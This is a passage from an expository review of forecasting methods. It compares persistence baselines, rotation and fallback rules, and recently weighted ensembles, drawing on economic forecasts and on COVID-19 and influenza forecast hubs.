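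Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, object to the rule itself because it can drop a method on weak evidence. Suppose persistence is much less accurate than a model in crises but almost equally accurate in calm periods. The test rejects equal accuracy because of the crises, and the rule then also selects a method for calm periods, based on whichever happens to have the smaller average loss. Bauer and Kazak instead test each state of the economy separately, so that they rule out a method only where the evidence against it is strong.

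### Which conditions predicted relative accuracy

In *Predicting Relative Forecasting Performance*, Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018) applied Giacomini and White's approach to monthly growth in US industrial production and to consumer price inflation. Their benchmark was an autoregression. For each target they built 117 rival models by adding one economic series at a time, such as housing starts or an interest rate. They estimated every model on the latest ten years of data and forecast one and twelve months ahead, from 1970 to early 2016.

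Averaged over the whole period, few rivals differed significantly from the autoregression, and most of those that did were worse. However, their relative performance varied greatly over time. For industrial production, the autoregression and the model with housing starts had nearly equal losses from the 1990s until the financial crisis, but the model with housing starts did much better around some recessions.

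Granziera and Sekhposyan then tested whether the state of the business cycle, financial conditions, economic uncertainty and the two models' past loss differentials predicted these swings. Twelve months ahead, the most useful predictors were whether unemployment had been above 6% in the previous month and how the two models had recently compared. One month ahead, indices of financial conditions were more useful. For industrial production, the economic models mostly did better in recessions, when credit was tight or when uncertainty was high. The results for inflation were more mixed, and some financial indices gave the opposite pattern. Correcting for the large number of tests reduced the number of rejections.

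These results suggest using the simple forecast in calm periods and the richer model in turbulent ones. Calm months are far more common, so the simple forecast usually looks better on average.

To see whether a forecaster could exploit the pattern, Granziera and Sekhposyan re-estimated the regression every month on the latest ten years of loss differentials. They used the economic model when the regression predicted that it would do better and the autoregression otherwise. For industrial production, switching in this way beat the autoregression alone for an average of about 59 of the 117 models one month ahead and 66 twelve months ahead. For inflation, it did so for only 29 and 40. A forecaster who had picked one of the 117 inflation models at random would probably have done better to stay with the autoregression. Switching reduced the root mean squared error by up to 21%, and gains were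 larger at twelve months than at one.

They also tried a blend whose weights depended on the same signals. The table gives the largest reduction in root mean squared error from any combination of model and signal, relative to the autoregression and to a plain average of the two forecasts.

| Target and horizon | Against the autoregression | Against a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 12% | 4% |
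| Industrial production, 12 months | 16% | 11% |
| Inflation, 1 month | 3.5% | 7% |
| Inflation, 12 months | 8.5% | 10.5% |

A forecaster could not have known in advance which combination would do best, so the gains available in practice were smaller. The data also include later revisions that forecasters did not have at the time. The results were similar, though, when Granziera and Sekhposyan estimated the regression on five or twenty years of loss differentials. Weights that used the signals usually did better than weights that ignored them. Requiring a statistically significant signal before switching from the autoregression made the forecasts slightly worse, because the rule then chose the economic model much less often.

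Granziera and Sekhposyan also describe a 2016 strategy by Kim and Swanson for forecasting the growth of gross domestic product. It switches between a naive benchmark and large models that condense many economic series into a few indices, depending on whether a measure of the severity of the business cycle passes a threshold. Kim and Swanson found sizable improvements in accuracy. Because this fallback rule doesn't use recent forecast errors, it can switch before a method fails. But it needs a timely reading of the business cycle, and the official dates of American recessions come out months late, so Granziera and Sekhposyan added signals such as the unemployment rate, which forecasters know within weeks.

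Rules based on past errors depend on the ranking of forecasts lasting. In 2006, Aiolfi and Timmermann studied this with a large set of models and economic series from the G7 countries, and found that the best models tended to stay among the best and the worst among the worst. They proposed sorting models into groups by past accuracy, averaging the forecasts within each group, and then weighting the groups. Yet Timmermann's later paper with Zhu on switching between forecasts cites the same work as evidence that past performance often predicts future performance poorly. Both readings can be right if models stay in the same group for longer than they keep their exact rank. A choice between two forecasts of similar accuracy would then depend on small differences that don't last.

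### The conditions for a gain from rotation

In *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, Zhu and Timmermann work out when Giacomini and White's rule, which they call dynamic rotation, should beat both of the forecasts it chooses between. Take an outcome $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$, where the forecaster knows $x$ in advance and $\varepsilon$ is a shock. The method forecasts $\beta x$ and the benchmark forecasts zero. Leaving aside errors in estimating $\beta$, the loss differential is

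$$\varepsilon^2 - (\beta x + \varepsilon)^2 = -\beta^2 x^2 - 2\beta x\,\varepsilon$$

The first part always favours the method. The second favours the benchmark when the shock goes against the forecast, and only this part can change the sign of the total. A useful signal must therefore help to predict the product $x\varepsilon$, which shows whether the method will overshoot. A variable can do this even if it does not help to predict whether the outcome will be high or low.

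Switching between the two forecasts gains little if $\beta$ is large, because the method is then better almost all the time, or if $\beta$ is close to zero, because the forecasts then nearly coincide. Zhu and Timmermann prove that in large samples the expected gain over either forecast is at least proportional to the strength of the predictor times the strength of the signal. The proof for this case assumes that the signal is stronger than the predictor, meaning that the signal's correlation with $x\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than $\beta$ as the sample grows. That is a demanding assumption in economics, where even good predictors of the outcome are rare.

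In their simulations, they estimated the method on 100 observations and the rotation regression on another 100, then forecast 200 periods. The table gives the squared error of rotation relative to the better of the two forecasts, so values below 1 mean that rotation was more accurate. The columns differ in the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor explains, and the rows differ in the correlation between the signal and $x\varepsilon$.

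| Correlation of the signal | 75% explained | 23% explained | 3% explained | Almost none explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.955 | 0.865 | 0.930 | 0.981 |
| 0.38 | 1.021 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.991 |
| 0.19 | 1.022 | 1.004 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| 0.06 | 1.018 | 1.015 | 1.005 | 1.004 |

With a strong signal and a moderately useful predictor, rotation lowered the squared error by 13.5%. When the correlation fell to 0.19, the gain almost disappeared. Rotating on a poor signal raised the error by at most about 2%, because the regression's intercept reflects which forecast is better on average and the rule mostly uses that forecast. The plain 10-period window can do much worse because it reacts to noise. Rotation did somewhat worse when the regression was estimated on 50 periods and somewhat better when it was estimated on 200.

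A plain average of the two forecasts did about as well as rotation when both the predictor and the signal were weak, but much worse when one forecast was far better than the other. When the signal was very strong, adding the product of the signal and $x$ to the model gave a squared error 5 to 10% lower than rotation did. A user of published forecasts can only rotate, because they see the forecast but not the $x$ behind it.

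### The Federal Reserve and the professional forecasters

In their first application, Zhu and Timmermann compared two sets of published forecasts for inflation in the GDP deflator, a broad price index, one to four quarters ahead between 1968 and 2014. One was the Greenbook, which the Federal Reserve's staff prepare before meetings on interest rates. The other was the average from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts from private economists. They estimated the rotation regression on the latest ten years of data, with three alternative signals. The most successful signal was the loss differential averaged over the last four quarters, the same trailing window that the simplest fallback rule uses.

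They measured outcomes both with the figures published two quarters after the quarter in question and with the figures as revised by the end of 2020. The table gives ratios of mean squared errors.

| Quarters ahead | Greenbook relative to survey, early figures | Rotation relative to Greenbook, early figures | Rotation relative to Greenbook, revised figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 1.043 | 0.874 |
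| 2 | 0.799 | 1.008 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.935 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.933 | 0.815 |

With the early figures, rotation's squared error was 7% lower than the Greenbook's at three and four quarters ahead, no lower at two, and 4% higher at one. The gains on revised figures are larger, at 13 to 20%, but they are a poor guide to what a forecaster could have achieved, because loss differentials based on data from 2020 contain information that nobody had when choosing between the forecasts.

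Even the 7% needs some caution, because it comes from the best of three signals. With the unemployment gap, which measures how far unemployment has risen above its recent low, rotation ranged from 1% better than the Greenbook to 9% worse on the early figures. With a signal based on the forecasts themselves, it was 3% better at the three-quarter horizon and level or slightly worse at the others. Zhu and Timmermann give the ratios without significance tests. An outside forecaster could not have applied the rule, because the Federal Reserve keeps each Greenbook confidential for about five years.

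The comparison with the survey is more robust. On the early figures, rotation beat the survey by 17 to 28% at every horizon and with all three signals. However, using the Greenbook throughout would have captured most of that gain. For a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which source is better, the main benefit of rotation is that it finds the better one and rarely does much worse than it.

### Stock returns

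The second application is less favourable. Zhu and Timmermann forecast the quarterly return on the S&P 500 in excess of the return on Treasury bills. Their benchmark was the average return over the previous twenty years. They compared it with 17 regressions, each using one predictor from an earlier study by Welch and Goyal, such as the dividend yield, inflation or the recent variance of share prices. After setting aside data to estimate the regressions and the rotation rule, they had 212 quarterly forecasts, from 1967 to 2019.

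Sixteen of the 17 regressions had a larger squared error than the historical mean. Rotation between each regression and the mean, with the unemployment gap as the signal, beat the mean for only three predictors. It beat the regression for ten of the 17 predictors and was at most 1% worse for the other seven. Rotation therefore protected a forecaster who had started with a poor regression, but it would usually have made one who had started with the historical mean less accurate. The simulations predict this outcome for a weak predictor and a weak signal.

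Rotation helped most with the regression on share-price variance, where it cut the squared error by 23%. That predictor contains extreme values, mostly from market crashes, which cause very large forecast errors. Rotation performed worse for this predictor when Zhu and Timmermann used recent loss differentials as the signal instead of the unemployment gap, because the extreme values also distorted the signal. A fallback rule based on recent squared errors has this weakness wherever a single period can dominate the average.

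Averaging the forecasts worked better than choosing among them. The plain average of the forecasts from all 17 regressions had a squared error 2.3% lower than that of the historical mean, although almost every regression on its own was less accurate than the mean. Switching between that average and the historical mean was about as accurate as always using the average.

### Benchmarks other than persistence

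Of these tests, only Atkeson and Ohanian's and one of Giacomini and White's comparisons used persistence as the benchmark. Granziera and Sekhposyan used an autoregression, and Zhu and Timmermann used the historical mean for stock returns and a second professional forecast for inflation. How far the results apply to persistence depends on the series.

Take a series whose successive values have a correlation of $\rho$, with the best forecast depending only on the latest value. An autoregression is then the same forecast as the best blend of persistence and the mean for wind power, and one step ahead the squared error of persistence is larger by a factor of

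$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, which is plausible for a slow-moving rate such as annual inflation, persistence has only 5% more squared error than the autoregression, so a fallback rule would do about as well with either forecast. Monthly growth in industrial production is much more erratic, and at a correlation of 0.3 persistence has 54% more squared error. A forecaster who replaced a model with last month's growth rate would lose most or all of the gains in Granziera and Sekhposyan's results.

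Each inflation model forecasts the difference between future inflation and the latest monthly rate, so a model that forecast no difference would be the persistence forecast. The autoregression is persistence plus a correction based on recent changes in inflation, so it is closer to persistence than its name suggests.

For shares, forecasting the historical mean return amounts to forecasting the last price plus its average rise. Persistence in the price forecasts a return of zero. If shares earned 2% a quarter on average with a standard deviation of 8%, forecasting the average instead of zero would reduce the squared error by about 6%. Repeating last quarter's return has about twice the squared error of the mean when returns are nearly unpredictable. The stock-return result therefore supports falling back to the last price plus its average rise rather than to the last return.

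The conditions for a gain carry over because the regression treats the two forecasts alike, but the 7% and 21% figures are specific to the pairs of forecasts used.

Simple benchmarks remain competitive with newer models of the American economy. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, tested six pretrained forecasting models on more than a hundred monthly series. Only Moirai, TimesFM and Chronos were competitive with a simple autoregression, even though the training data of some models, including Moirai, contained many of the series. The better pretrained models were about as accurate as established econometric models or slightly worse, and they occasionally produced an unreasonable forecast. They did relatively better after the pandemic, a period their training data also covered. A hybrid of the two kinds of model gave the most accurate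 and reliable forecasts.

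## COVID-19 forecasts

COVID-19 offers more chances than recessions, which are rare, to see how a fallback rule behaves at a turn, because it went through several waves in two years and dozens of teams published forecasts every week. In the United States these forecasts went to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in April 2020. Teams forecast weekly deaths, and from July 2020 weekly cases, up to four weeks ahead for each state. The Hub combined the teams' forecasts into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. From late July 2020 the ensemble took the median of the teams' forecasts, so one extreme forecast could not move it far.

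### The Hub's baseline

Teams gave a range of likely outcomes as well as a central forecast, so the Hub needed a persistence forecast with a range. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub built one. The central forecast, or median, is the latest weekly count at every horizon. For the range, the Hub collects all past week-to-week changes in the state, includes each change again with the opposite sign, and applies them to the latest count.

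Suppose a state reports 100, 120, 150 and 140 deaths in four successive weeks. The weekly changes are +20, +30 and −10, and adding their opposites gives a set that runs from −30 to +30. The baseline's forecast for the next week therefore ranges from 110 to 170, with a median of 140, the latest count. Without the opposites, the median would be 160, and the baseline would no longer be a persistence forecast. For each further week, the Hub adds another change from the same set, which widens the range, and it raises any negative count to zero.

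### The weighted interval score

A score for ranges has to penalise outcomes that fall outside the range, but it also has to penalise width, or every team would forecast anything from zero to a million. Take a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. If the outcome is $y$, the interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

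Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give the example of a 50% range from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The score is 60, which is the width of the range (20) plus 4 times the 10 by which the outcome missed it. For a 95% range the multiplier is 40, because outcomes should rarely fall outside it.

The weighted interval score combines the median $m$ with $K$ ranges:

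$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. With a median of 50 and only the range above, the score is (10 + 15) / 1.5 = 16.7. A team that forecast 50 with no spread would score 20, because the formula then reduces to the absolute error. If the outcome had been 50, the forecast with the range would have scored 3.3 and the one without it 0. A team gets the lowest expected score by reporting the range it actually believes.

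The evaluations below divide each model's score by the baseline's and adjust for the weeks and states each team skipped. A relative score of 0.61 corresponds to a skill score of 0.39 against persistence.

### Deaths

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, on forecasts of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Eighteen had a relative score below 1, meaning they were more accurate than the baseline. The ensemble was the most accurate at 0.61, just ahead of the best individual models at 0.63 and 0.64. Four of the 18 beat the baseline by 8% or less, and the worst model scored 3.17.

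As with wind power, persistence was harder to beat at short range. The table gives average scores across the states.

| Weeks ahead | Models that beat the baseline | Baseline's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 19 | 70.1 | 39.9 |

The baseline's score nearly doubled between the one-week and four-week horizons, much as the error of a persistence forecast doubles on a random walk. The best model's score grew by 60%, so its skill relative to the baseline rose from 0.30 to 0.43.

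Few models kept their advantage throughout the pandemic. Cramer and colleagues divided the period into four phases, each containing a national rise and fall in deaths. Only the ensemble and three individual models beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three phases. The ensemble beat the baseline in every state. Its four-week score was better than the baseline's in every week of the evaluation, and its one-week score was worse in only three weeks. A forecaster with access to the ensemble would therefore have gained almost nothing by falling back to persistence. But one who relied on a single model had roughly a one-in-three chance of picking a model that did no better than the baseline over the whole period.

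Reporting errors also made persistence forecasts less accurate. When a state added a backlog of old deaths to one week's count, the baseline repeated the spike in its next forecast, while most other models were less affected.

### Cases

Case forecasts were much less accurate relative to persistence. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021. Seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, 11 did at national level, and only six did at both. Scores and ranges were worse four weeks ahead than one.

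Lopez and colleagues also used an estimate of the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) to sort the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. They compared each team's score in a phase with the baseline's average over all phases. Most teams did better than that average at peaks and low points, and worse while cases were rising or falling. The baseline did relatively well at peaks, where a flat forecast is nearly right. It did less well at low points because its range was too wide.

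A flat forecast is always too low while cases are rising, yet the baseline outscored most teams even in those weeks. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider range. The teams forecast too small a rise and were too sure of it. During the growth phases of the winter 2020 wave and the Delta and Omicron variant waves, the teams' ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. A team could therefore have gained part of persistence's advantage on cases by widening its own ranges.

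The most accurate team forecast, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models, which its developers weighted by hand each week based on the previous week's performance. It beat the baseline in all four phases, but its developers stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it was tested on fewer turning points than the other forecasts.

### Withdrawing a forecast

In September 2021 the Hub shortened its main ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks ahead to one, and its hospital admission forecasts from 28 days to 14. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), members of the Hub's team, explained that death forecasts had been reliable at all horizons, but longer-range case and hospital forecasts had shown repeated, sustained lapses in accuracy, especially at key points in the larger waves. The Hub kept producing the longer forecasts in a separate ensemble.

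The Hub based this fallback decision on recent performance, but it fell back to no forecast instead of persistence. Persistence would not have been more accurate on average, because the ensemble's case forecasts beat the baseline at every geographic scale that Lopez and colleagues examined. The Hub's complaint was about reliability, since cases too often fell outside the stated range that people used for planning. As with the tracking signal in product forecasting, an alarm about a method's errors did not mean that the benchmark was better.

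The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts altogether on 22 December 2021. The last set it published, at the start of the Omicron wave, had the worst scores of the whole period, and in most places the number of cases fell outside the 95% range at every horizon. An agency that waits for repeated failures before it stops will already have published the forecast that prompts it to stop. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes later rules under which the CDC regularly updated which horizons its own ensemble covered, based on recent forecast performance. Those rules could restore a horizon as well as remove it.

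### Recent errors around a turn

During an epidemic, the persistence forecast does well compared with other forecasts when counts plateau and badly when they rise or fall fast. A fallback rule relies on past data, so the epidemic may have entered a new phase by the time the rule responds.

In the invented example below, cases in weeks 1 to 4 were 100, 110, 100 and 110. A trend forecast adds the latest weekly change to the latest count. The fallback rule uses persistence if its total absolute error over the previous two weeks was smaller, and the trend forecast otherwise.

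| Week | Cases | Persistence error | Trend error | Rule chooses | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Persistence | 10 |
| 6 | 140 | 40 | 50 | Persistence | 40 |
| 7 | 200 | 60 | 20 | Persistence | 60 |
| 8 | 280 | 80 | 20 | Trend | 20 |
| 9 | 380 | 100 | 20 | Trend | 20 |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | 80 | Trend | 80 |
| 11 | 320 | 80 | 100 | Trend | 100 |
| 12 | 240 | 80 | 0 | Persistence | 80 |
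| 13 | 170 | 70 | 10 | Trend | 10 |
| 14 | 120 | 50 | 20 | Trend | 20 |

The rule picks the wrong forecast four times, each within a week or two of a turn in cases. In week 7 it still picks persistence because of the plateau, although cases are already climbing. In weeks 10 and 11 it picks the trend forecast because of the climb, just as cases level off and start to fall. In week 12 it picks persistence because the trend forecast had larger errors at the peak, although cases are now falling by 80 a week. Over the ten weeks, the errors add up to 440 for the rule, 340 for the trend forecast and 590 for persistence.

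Longer horizons make this worse because each extra week of horizon delays the evidence by a week, as in the simulated series. If the forecasts are for two weeks ahead and the trend forecast adds the latest change twice, the rule makes the wrong choice for each of weeks 11 to 14. Its errors in those weeks add up to 730, more than the 510 for the trend forecast or the 490 for persistence.

The Hub's forecasts followed the same pattern. Lopez and colleagues found that teams predicted an increase most often in the weeks when cases were peaking. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

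### Weights from the last twelve weeks

Ray and colleagues tested whether the Hub should give more weight to models with a good recent record. In the version they chose, the ensemble took the ten models with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks. If $r_m$ is the relative score of model $m$, its weight was

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

The formula resembles the exponential weights used for electricity load, but it uses a trailing window instead of the whole record. Each week they chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over that window. With $\theta = 5$, a model with a relative score of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one that matches the baseline. They compared these trained ensembles with an untrained one that took the plain median of all models.

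The trained ensembles were more accurate for both cases and deaths during the method's development, up to April 2021. With the settings then fixed, they were again more accurate for deaths but worse for cases in new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. This is unusually good evidence about a rule based on recent errors, because the test covered two large waves after the method was chosen, and the weights used only the counts available at the time.

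Ray and colleagues think the difference arises mainly because deaths follow cases. A model of deaths can use the cases already reported, so the best ones often predicted changes of direction, and they kept performing well for long periods. The trained ensemble gave these models high weights and beat the untrained median nearly every week. Cases have no comparable early signal. The case models with the best recent records were often just extending the current trend, and giving them more weight made the ensemble overshoot further at the peak.

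In two cases, the trained ensemble raised a model's weight just as that model's accuracy fell sharply. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub that predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. In January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky was one of a few models that predicted the rise of Omicron, but it then overshot near the peak.

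They also calculated, with hindsight, the best weights for each week. These were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even knowing the latest week's best weights exactly would have helped little in choosing the following week's.

Capping the weight of any single model at 0.2 or 0.3 considerably improved the average score for case forecasts, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or higher made little difference. Ray and colleagues tested the caps on data they had already seen, so the gain is less certain than their main results. The Hub switched to the trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021 and adopted a cap of 0.3 in January 2022.

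In a parallel European hub, the trained ensembles did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many countries few of the top ten models provided forecasts. The American result for deaths thus depended on a large pool of models that all covered the same places.

### Hospital admissions in England

Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, forecast daily admissions for up to 129 English hospital trusts, each a small group of hospitals, on 30 weekly dates from October 2020 to April 2021. Their persistence baseline repeated the last day's admissions. They compared it with an average of simple time-series methods, two models that used local case numbers, and an ensemble of all three. The ensemble's error, measured by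 the interval score, was 29% lower than that of persistence seven days ahead and 24% lower 14 days ahead. Seven days ahead, the time-series average beat persistence on 29 of the 30 dates. They conclude that assuming no change was rarely better than including at least a trend.

The comparison makes persistence look somewhat weaker than it is, because a single day's admissions to a few hospitals are much noisier than a weekly count like the one the Hub's baseline uses.

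At 14 days, a model that converted cases into admissions scored about 9% worse than persistence. The model needed a forecast of future cases, and when Meakin and colleagues gave it the actual cases instead, its error fell by 38% and it beat persistence comfortably. Hospital forecasts can use cases as an early signal, but beyond the few days between a positive test and an admission, they depend on case forecasts, which are difficult to make.

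They also replaced a case forecast with a simple time-series forecast if the original was missing, if the top of its range exceeded the local population, or if it exceeded 1,000 times the latest count. Like OpenSTEF's check for missing data, this fallback rule did not depend on past errors. It catches a broken model but not a plausible forecast that misses the peak.

### Influenza

Influenza returns every winter, so the same test can be run over several seasons. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, applied Ray and colleagues' formula, with the cap of 0.3, to forecasts of US hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. They set the weights from the last two, four or six weeks and combined the models by weighted median or weighted mean. The baseline was again persistence with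 a range. The table gives national scores relative to the untrained median, so values below 1 are better.

| Forecast | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Persistence | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

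In every season at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median, but the best ensemble changed from season to season. The six-week median was better in the first two seasons and worse in the third, which had several peaks and rapid changes. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit such seasons and long windows may suit calmer ones, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which kind of season to expect. The weighted mean also performed very badly in 2022–23, when the national results covered only 14 weeks.

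The state-level results are more favourable to recent weights. The two-week median beat the untrained median in all three seasons, by 13%, 3% and 4%, and the two-week mean did so by 11%, 2% and 4%. Some of this consistency could be luck, because there were six trained versions. Frutos and colleagues still prefer the untrained median until one trained version beats it more reliably. The weights also can't be used until several weeks of forecasts are available, because the participating models change from year to year.

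Persistence was 36 to 78% worse than the untrained median of the models nationally and 35 to 66% worse across the states. That median is a much better fallback than persistence when a forecaster doubts the weights.

### Synthetic outbreaks and rules based on the phase

Because past accuracy is a poor guide when an epidemic changes direction, Ray and colleagues suggested weights that depend on its current trend. This is similar to choosing economic forecasts by the state of the business cycle. But one epidemic contains few examples of each phase. To get more examples, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee simulated 324 outbreaks in a population of a million for *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026). The outbreaks differed in how severe the disease was, how quickly it progressed and how people's movements changed, for example through lockdowns.

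One study tested 14 models that forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead. The baseline was the average of the last seven days, a smoothed version of the persistence forecast. The best model depended strongly on the reproduction number. A model that forecast hospital numbers, infections and mobility together ranked near the top while infections were growing fast, but six others beat it when transmission was low.

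Béchade and colleagues used this pattern to build an adaptive ensemble. It sorts the current reproduction number into five bands, takes the five models that ranked best in that band on half of the simulated outbreaks, and weights them by rank. On the other half, the ensemble had the best average rank under the interval score, and the median of all models was a close second. The result held when they estimated the reproduction number from infections instead of taking it from the simulation.

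They then applied both ensembles to COVID-19 data from 2020 for Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. They refitted the models but kept the weights learned from the simulations. The table gives average percentage errors, excluding the worst 5% of each method's forecasts.

| Forecast | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day average (baseline) | 26% | 38% |
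| Plain median of the models | 14% | 27% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 15% | 56% |

The adaptive ensemble nearly matched the median at seven days, but at 14 days it was far worse than the baseline. It still beat the median in 40% of the individual 14-day forecasts, so a minority of very large errors probably accounts for much of the gap. Weights learned from simulated outbreaks did not carry over reliably to real ones, where reports are late and noisy and governments change their policies.

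Fifteen of the 19 other methods, including the ensembles, beat the baseline at seven days, but only two did at 14. In the Hub's results for deaths, by contrast, more models beat persistence at longer horizons. The error measure may partly explain the difference. A percentage error cannot exceed 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high, so it heavily penalizes models that extend a rising curve past its peak, an error that a nearly flat forecast avoids.

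Béchade and colleagues also found that when the 14 models disagreed more, the median of their forecasts tended to have a larger percentage error seven days later. The correlation was 0.51, and the highest value possible under a simple statistical model was about 0.6. A forecaster can measure this disagreement on the day of the forecast, before a turn has produced any errors. But it indicates only that the ensemble may miss by a lot, and persistence could miss by a lot too if the models disagree about how fast a wave will grow.
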